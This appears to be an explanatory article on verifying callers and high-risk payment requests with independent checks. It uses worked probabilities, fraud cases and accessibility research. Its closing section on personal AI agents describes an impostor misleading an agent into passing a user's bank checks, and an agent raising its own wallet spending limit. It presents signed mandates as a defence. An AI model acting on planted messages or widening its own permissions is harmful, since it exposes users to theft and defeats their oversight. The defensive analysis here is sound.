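BVI passed all 27 of its automated tests, which ran on a simulated ledger. The tests show that the software's logic works, but they do not show how long the check would take on a live call or whether people would heed the result. In a separate simulation, attackers changed the caller's number on its way through the network. With a quarter of phone companies taking part, BVI detected 20.6% of these changes, compared with 0.1% for a design that needs every company on the route to take part.

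An impostor who steals a bank's signing key, or a dishonest employee with access to it, would still pass the identity check. BVI therefore adds a synthetic speech detector, which can remove the "verified" mark but never grant it.

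## Combining independent checks for high-risk requests

Every way of checking a caller can fail, so a large payment or a change to an account needs more than one check. *Multi-source verification* means acting only when several sources agree and no single compromise would give an attacker control of all of them. The compromise may be a stolen phone, a hijacked number, a customer who believes an impostor or an employee who takes bribes.

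### When three checks are one source

Suppose Nadia's bank confirms a new payee with a texted code, an emailed link and an approval in its app. A thief watches her type her phone's PIN, then snatches the phone while it is unlocked. He can read the text and the email, and if the app accepts the phone's PIN, he can approve the request too. The bank records three successful checks, but they show only that someone has the phone and knows its PIN.

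Many people's accounts depend on a single device. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024), a user study, found that several participants depended entirely on their main phone, and that 17 might lose access to their Apple accounts if they lost it. Anyone who had the phone could get in as easily as its owner. A service usually can't tell whether a customer's authenticator app, text messages and saved password are all on one device. The study recommends that services encourage people to spread their sign-in methods over different devices.

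Factors can also depend on each other in less visible ways. *Excavating Vulnerabilities Lurking in Multi-Factor Authentication Protocols* (2024) concludes that one factor must not be derived from another or used to keep another secret. If the PIN that approves payments also opens Nadia's password manager, anyone who learns the PIN also gets the password.

Payment law addresses this problem but leaves room for interpretation. The FCA's *Article 9 Independence of the elements*, a UK rule with the same wording as the EU's, requires banks to ensure that a breach of one factor doesn't compromise the others. If a customer uses a multi-purpose device such as a phone, the bank must take extra measures, including running the software in separate secure environments. BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, points out that the EU standards don't specify in detail how to do this, so phones without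 hardware protection can also qualify. It wants a firmer definition of independence, perhaps with a list of obvious violations. The Reserve Bank of India's similar rule has more force because banks must fully compensate customers for any loss from a payment that didn't comply with the Reserve Bank's directions.

A bank can test its own checks by listing single events and working out which checks each event would defeat:

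| Single event | Texted code | Emailed link | App approval | Branch visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief has the unlocked phone | Defeated | Defeated | Defeated if the thief knows the PIN | Holds |
| An impostor takes over the number | Defeated | Holds, unless a texted code resets the mailbox | Holds, unless a texted code enrols a new phone | Holds |
| Malware controls the phone | Defeated | Defeated | Often defeated | Holds |
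| The customer believes the impostor | Defeated | Defeated | Defeated | Holds only if staff question her reasons |

The fraud in the last row is the hardest to prevent, because every check that goes through Nadia fails once the impostor has convinced her. To stop it, the bank needs evidence from somebody who hasn't spoken to the impostor.

### How much a shared weakness costs

Suppose a bank uses two checks, and each wrongly accepts 5% of impostors. If the checks are independent, an impostor gets past both with a probability of

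0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Now suppose that in 2% of attempts a single event, such as the theft of an unlocked phone, defeats both checks, while each check's overall failure rate stays at 5%. The other three percentage points must come from the 98% of attempts without that event, so each check fails in 0.03 / 0.98 = 3.06% of those. An impostor then gets past both with a probability of

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² = 0.0209, or about 2.1%

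This is more than eight times the figure for independent checks, but a bank that tested each check separately would not detect the difference, because neither check performs any worse alone.

Adding a third check exposed to the same event would reduce impostors' success rate only from 2.1% to 2.0%. The bank would gain far more by moving one of the two existing checks to a different device. If the move reduced the shared event from 2% of attempts to 0.5%, impostors would get past both checks in about 0.7% of attempts.

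Extra checks also turn away genuine customers. Suppose there are three checks, and each wrongly refuses 2% of genuine users:

| Rule | Genuine users refused | Impostors admitted if the checks are independent | Impostors admitted if one event defeats all three in 2% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one particular check | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Pass any two of the three | 0.12% | 0.73% | 2.3% |
| Pass all three | 5.9% | 0.013% | 2.0% |

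Requiring users to pass all three checks rather than any two refuses 50 times as many genuine users. If the checks are independent, the stricter rule admits about one fifty-eighth as many impostors, but if they share a weakness, it stops hardly any more impostors than the two-check rule.

The right rule therefore depends on how common impostors are and how much damage one can do. If a bank gets 100,000 genuine requests and 100 fraudulent ones, requiring all three checks turns away about 5,760 more customers than requiring any two, and on average stops less than one extra impostor. That isn't worthwhile for a change of phone number, but it may be for a €5 million transfer, since a company makes few such payments and could lose the full amount to one mistake.

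These percentages are illustrative and apply to impostors who try every check with equal effort. A real impostor who needs to pass any two checks will choose the easiest two. A bank that uses this rule should make sure even its weakest pair of checks is secure enough for the request.

### A company transfer of €5 million

Suppose a company's treasurer gets a call from someone who sounds like the chief executive and wants €5 million sent abroad for an acquisition. The company could require all of the following:

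1. **Record and end the call.** The treasurer writes down the request and the number it came from, then hangs up. She doesn't enter the payment yet.
2. **Call back.** She rings the chief executive on the number in a protected contact record and reads out the amount, the payee and the purpose.
3. **Check where the deal came from.** A second approver, who hasn't spoken to the chief executive about it, asks the legal department whether the acquisition exists. He confirms the account with the seller, using a number that the company held before the request. He records his findings before he sees the treasurer's.
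4. **Approve separately.** Each signs in with a security key on their own computer and approves the same amount and account.
5. **Wait.** The company's bank holds the payment until the next working day and notifies a director outside the deal, who can stop the payment but can't speed it up.

The treasurer and the second approver separately consult three sources: the chief executive, the legal department and the seller. The third step matters because a call-back reaches only the person who passed on the request. At Fideuram, the head of treasury could have called the real chairman, who believed the deal was genuine and would have confirmed it.

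Nobody involved in the deal, including the chief executive, may waive a step. Two directors who have taken no part in it may shorten the wait, but they can't remove the call-back or the second approver. If the chief executive is on a plane, the payment waits, or a deputy the board named in advance confirms it. If the phones are down, the treasurer confirms in person. The company can avoid most of the delay by doing these checks as soon as negotiations begin, since the legal department usually knows about a genuine acquisition in advance.

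Xavier suggests that an employee who gets an unusual request on a video call should ask the requester for a second factor, such as a phone approval or a one-time code. The approval is a reasonable addition, but asking executives to read out codes is a bad idea because it teaches them to do what impostors ask.

Ashraf predicts that as call-backs become normal, more fraudsters will intercept them and answer in a cloned voice. Nobody has yet tested that prediction, but it is a good reason to confirm requests with people at more than one number.

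### A customer changing a phone number

A new phone number moves no money, but the bank will use it for later codes, alerts and call-backs. An impostor who changes it can therefore pass checks that the bank hasn't made yet. Suppose Nadia asks her bank to replace her number:

1. **Open a pending change.** The bank keeps using the old number for now.
2. **Confirm with an existing authenticator.** Nadia approves the change with a passkey or with the app on a phone she enrolled earlier.
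3. **Test the new number.** The bank texts a code to it. This catches typing errors and shows that the requester controls the number, but says nothing about who they are.
4. **Warn every existing contact.** The bank notifies the old number, her email address and her other devices, and explains how to stop the change.
5. **Wait 48 hours.** During this time, the bank blocks payments to new payees. It then switches to the new number, but for another week it doesn't accept a code sent there as evidence for account recovery.

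The two main checks are approval from the existing authenticator and warnings sent to the old contact details, where no objection within 48 hours counts as weak evidence that Nadia agrees to the change. These checks may not be independent, because a thief with her unlocked phone can approve the change and delete the warnings. At least one warning should therefore go to another device, such as a tablet, or to a relative she has named.

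If Nadia no longer has her old number or any enrolled device, she can prove her identity at a branch or repeat the original identity check, but the wait still applies. Her card keeps working for everyday purchases in the meantime. A call-centre agent may not shorten the wait, however urgent her story sounds. Only a supervisor who hasn't spoken to her may do so, and only after an in-person check.

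### A relative asking for money

Families don't have supervisors or audit logs, so their procedure has to be short enough to remember. Suppose Nadia's father gets a call from a woman who sounds like her, says she has had an accident and asks for 3,000 euros. He uses three sources and requires any two to agree:

1. He asks for two words from the family's numbered list.
2. Whatever she answers, he hangs up and rings Nadia's usual number.
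3. He rings someone who is with her or has seen her that day.
4. He waits an hour before sending anything, and doesn't pay into an account whose details came only from the caller.

If Nadia answers her usual number and knows nothing about an accident, he knows the request was fake. If a woman answers in Nadia's voice and asks for money, he still needs a second source, because an impostor may have taken over the number.

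If his sister, the third source, says she has also heard about the accident, he should ask how she heard. The same impostor may have called her, in which case her confirmation adds nothing.

Nadia's phone may really have broken in the accident, and her copy of the list may be at home. Her father can look up the hospital's number himself and ask the staff to give her a message. If only one check succeeds, he doesn't send the 3,000 euros. He and one other relative may agree to override this rule, but only for an amount the family has decided in advance it can afford to lose, perhaps 100 euros. The caller has no say in this decision, even if she cries or begs him not to tell anyone.

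### What organisations need behind the checks

#### A contact record that is hard to change

A call-back protects against fraud only if the phone number on record is genuine. Queensland Audit Office's *Strengthening your internal controls against emerging fraud risks* therefore tells public bodies to be suspicious of supplier requests to change contact details as well as bank details. A fraudster may change the phone number first and the bank account a month later, so that the verification call reaches an accomplice.

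A company can treat such a change much like a customer's new phone number. An employee confirms it through the old contact details, the system imposes a delay, and nobody who can edit the record can also approve payments. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* adds that companies should keep their supplier lists small and check for suppliers that share a bank account.

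The evidence for a change also has to come from a source other than the requester. In Milwaukee, the comptroller's office accepted a letter that appeared to come from a bank as proof of a supplier's new account. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the letter was forged, that the email came from an address ending in .us instead of .com, and that nobody made a second check.

According to the Massachusetts Comptroller's *Protect Vendor Payments*, the state never asks suppliers to confirm bank details by email or through an electronic signature service. Staff must verify the requester in person or by phone, and if by phone, they should call back the number on record.

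#### A second approver who looks for separate evidence

Extra approvers may add little protection if they all look at the same false documents. In Baltimore, a fraudster gained access to a supplier's account in the city's payment system, then submitted fake voided cheques and several requests to change the supplier's bank details. CBS News reports that two more employees approved the change in February. The city then sent $803,384.44 on 21 February and $721,236.60 on 10 March. The fraud surfaced on 13 March, after the fraudster's bank reported suspicious activity. According to the city's inspector general, the rules at the time didn't require staff to verify suppliers' contacts or bank changes by phone.

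Researchers have studied two-person checks most closely in hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of how well nurses follow this rule. In one study, nurses made the required second check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were independent. In most of the other checks, the second nurse already knew the first one's answer, and these "primed" checks brought no significant benefit.

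A classic comparison cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a fall of about 29%. If the second nurse had independently caught 95% of the first one's errors, the rate would have dropped to about 0.15. A gap roughly as large as that between 0.15 and 2.12 would be expected if both nurses tended to miss the same errors, though nurses may also miss more than 5% of errors.

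Zhao and colleagues list reasons that are also familiar in offices, such as interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second person. Each checker may rely on the other, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes the second check as "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts.

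Two-person approval of payments may work even less well than double-checking in hospitals, because hospital errors are mostly accidents, while a fraudster can prepare the same lie for both approvers. Companies should address this the same way hospitals should, by requiring the second check only for high-risk requests, giving the second approver time to do it, and having them obtain their own evidence before they see the first person's conclusion.

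#### Permission to refuse, and rehearsals

Staff will not hold up a payment that the chief executive wants if they expect to suffer for it. The written rule should state that nobody may punish an employee for completing the checks, even when the request turns out to be genuine and the delay costs money. Senior managers can help by complying without complaint when an employee calls them back.

Logs should record who made each call-back, which number they dialled and who approved any override. A manager outside the payment team can then check whether overrides cluster around one executive, or whether second approvers routinely approve requests in ten seconds.

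Rehearsals reveal problems that logs miss. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, participants spotted or avoided a median of six out of eight errors and hazards, but completed a median of only one of the seven double-check steps. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other steps. Counting only the errors caught would have hidden how many steps staff skipped. A company could send its finance team a harmless test request and record which steps they complete, as well as whether they pay.

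Large organisations can't assume their controls are adequate. In *Audit of the processes to change vendor bank account information* (2025), the United Nations' internal auditors (OIOS) examined how the Secretariat changes suppliers' bank details. The public summary lists three important recommendations, none marked as implemented. The full audit is confidential, so outsiders can't tell what problems the auditors found.

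### People whom the checks exclude

In practice, the same genuine users fail repeatedly, so refusals are not spread evenly as they are in the arithmetic above. For *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people, most of whom used US government services such as Social Security, and analysed 219 Reddit posts.

One participant had to leave the sign-in page to fetch an emailed code, but whenever she returned, the page had reset and sent her a new one. Another repeatedly failed to take an acceptable photo of her identity document and lost online access to her benefit letters. At a government office, a blind visitor had to say her Social Security number aloud because she couldn't use the screen.

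Oommen and Sharma argue that inaccessible checks also weaken security, because people who need a service find ways around them. Participants shared private details with sighted helpers. One gave false answers to security questions because relatives' obituaries can reveal the true ones. People who do this can lock themselves out if they forget the false answers.

The study can't show how common these problems are. The interview sample is small, and only four of the Reddit posts concern screen readers or visual puzzles. Many of the other posts may therefore describe difficulties that sighted people have too. The interviews are still good evidence of how particular checks fail.

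A choice of checks helps only if the alternatives don't fail for the same reason. Suppose a bank requires customers to pass any two of three checks, each of which refuses 2% of genuine customers. If failures were independent, the bank would refuse about 0.12% of genuine customers. That rises to about 1.0% if 1% of customers can't pass any of the checks because all three rely on sight, and nearly all of those refused are the same people every time.

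Better design can remove much of this difficulty. One participant could use Apple's Face ID without help because it guides the user with sound and vibration, but he found ID.me, an identity service that also checks faces, much less accessible. Two others preferred fingerprints. One of them had also verified his identity on a video call with a company's employee, but found that services almost never offer that option.

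Generative AI makes the choice harder because cloned voices have made the telephone less trustworthy, and several participants relied on it as their most accessible route. In early 2025, the US Social Security Administration removed phone verification for many services, which left people to verify online or travel to an office. After protests, it exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare from the change. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate that in 35 states, more than 10% of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office.

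A bank could still offer human help by telephone but verify the customer's identity another way, such as with a passkey that the customer unlocks with a fingerprint. The accessible route has to be as secure as the others, because impostors will use it too if it is easier to pass. Some participants had already devised their own protections. After a neighbour lost $15,000 to a fake family emergency call, one woman and her relatives agreed on code words.

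### Personal AI agents

A personal AI agent is software that reads messages and acts for its user, for example by answering email or buying a train ticket. To do this, it may need access to several things that a bank treats as separate evidence of the user's identity.

*Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tests how well such agents withstand social engineering. It gives its agent realistic powers. The agent answers messages and phone calls for the user and can retrieve saved logins, payment passwords, bank cards and identity documents. It can also recognise people by comparing them with stored photographs, but a good face swap would match those photographs.

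Suppose Nadia gives an AI agent her saved passwords and lets it read her texts and email. Her bank asks for a password, a texted code and a click on an emailed link, and the agent can supply all three. An impostor may be able to pass these checks by sending a message that misleads the agent, even while Nadia is asleep, without stealing her phone or deceiving her.

Circle offers digital wallets that AI agents can operate. A user signs in with a code sent by email, and the session lasts 28 days. Circle tells users never to give an agent unrestricted access to that mailbox, because anyone who can read the code can open the wallet and change its spending rules. These rules can cap transfers over a period or restrict them to approved recipients, and Circle asks for a second emailed code when a user sets one. The second code protects against an agent without access to the mailbox, but an agent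 that can read the first code can also read the second and could raise its own limit.

#### Signed permissions with limits

A safer design gives the agent a narrow permission of its own, so that it never needs the user's password or codes. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out such a scheme, in which the signed permissions are called *mandates*. If Nadia wants a train ticket for at most 120 euros, the process runs roughly as follows:

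1. Her agent drafts an "open" mandate that contains these limits, an expiry time and the agent's own public key.
2. A trusted screen shows her the limits, and she approves and signs them. Ordinary software must run this screen, without a language model, so that a misled agent can't change what she sees.
3. The agent chooses a ticket, and the seller signs the details and the price.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase with its private key.
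5. The seller checks the purchase against Nadia's limits, and the company that supplies her payment details checks the payment. Both use fixed rules, not a language model's judgement.
6. The agent receives signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If an impostor persuades the agent to buy a 500-euro gift card, the purchase breaks the mandate's limits and the seller should refuse it. A stolen copy of the mandate is useless without the agent's private key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task.

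An impostor can still trick the agent into a bad purchase within the limits, such as a worthless ticket for 119 euros. Nadia may also sign limits that are far too wide, particularly if she has to approve several every day. To stop an agent from spending the same permission twice, AP2 forbids it to present another open mandate unless the seller or payment company rejected the previous one. But that rule binds the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker, so the companies that check mandates should also refuse any mandate that has already been used for a payment.

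The industry hasn't yet agreed on a common standard. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it had begun work on one, using AP2, which Google contributed, and a related framework from Mastercard. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has published a draft framework for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the draft would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the customer had authorised the agent to do, information they don't routinely share today.

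A mandate limits only the payments that pass through the scheme. If Nadia's agent can also read her bank's codes in her messages, it can sign in to the bank directly and avoid the limits. She can prevent this by keeping one factor the agent can't operate, such as a security key she has to touch. Her bank can require that factor for new payees and for any change to the agent's permissions.
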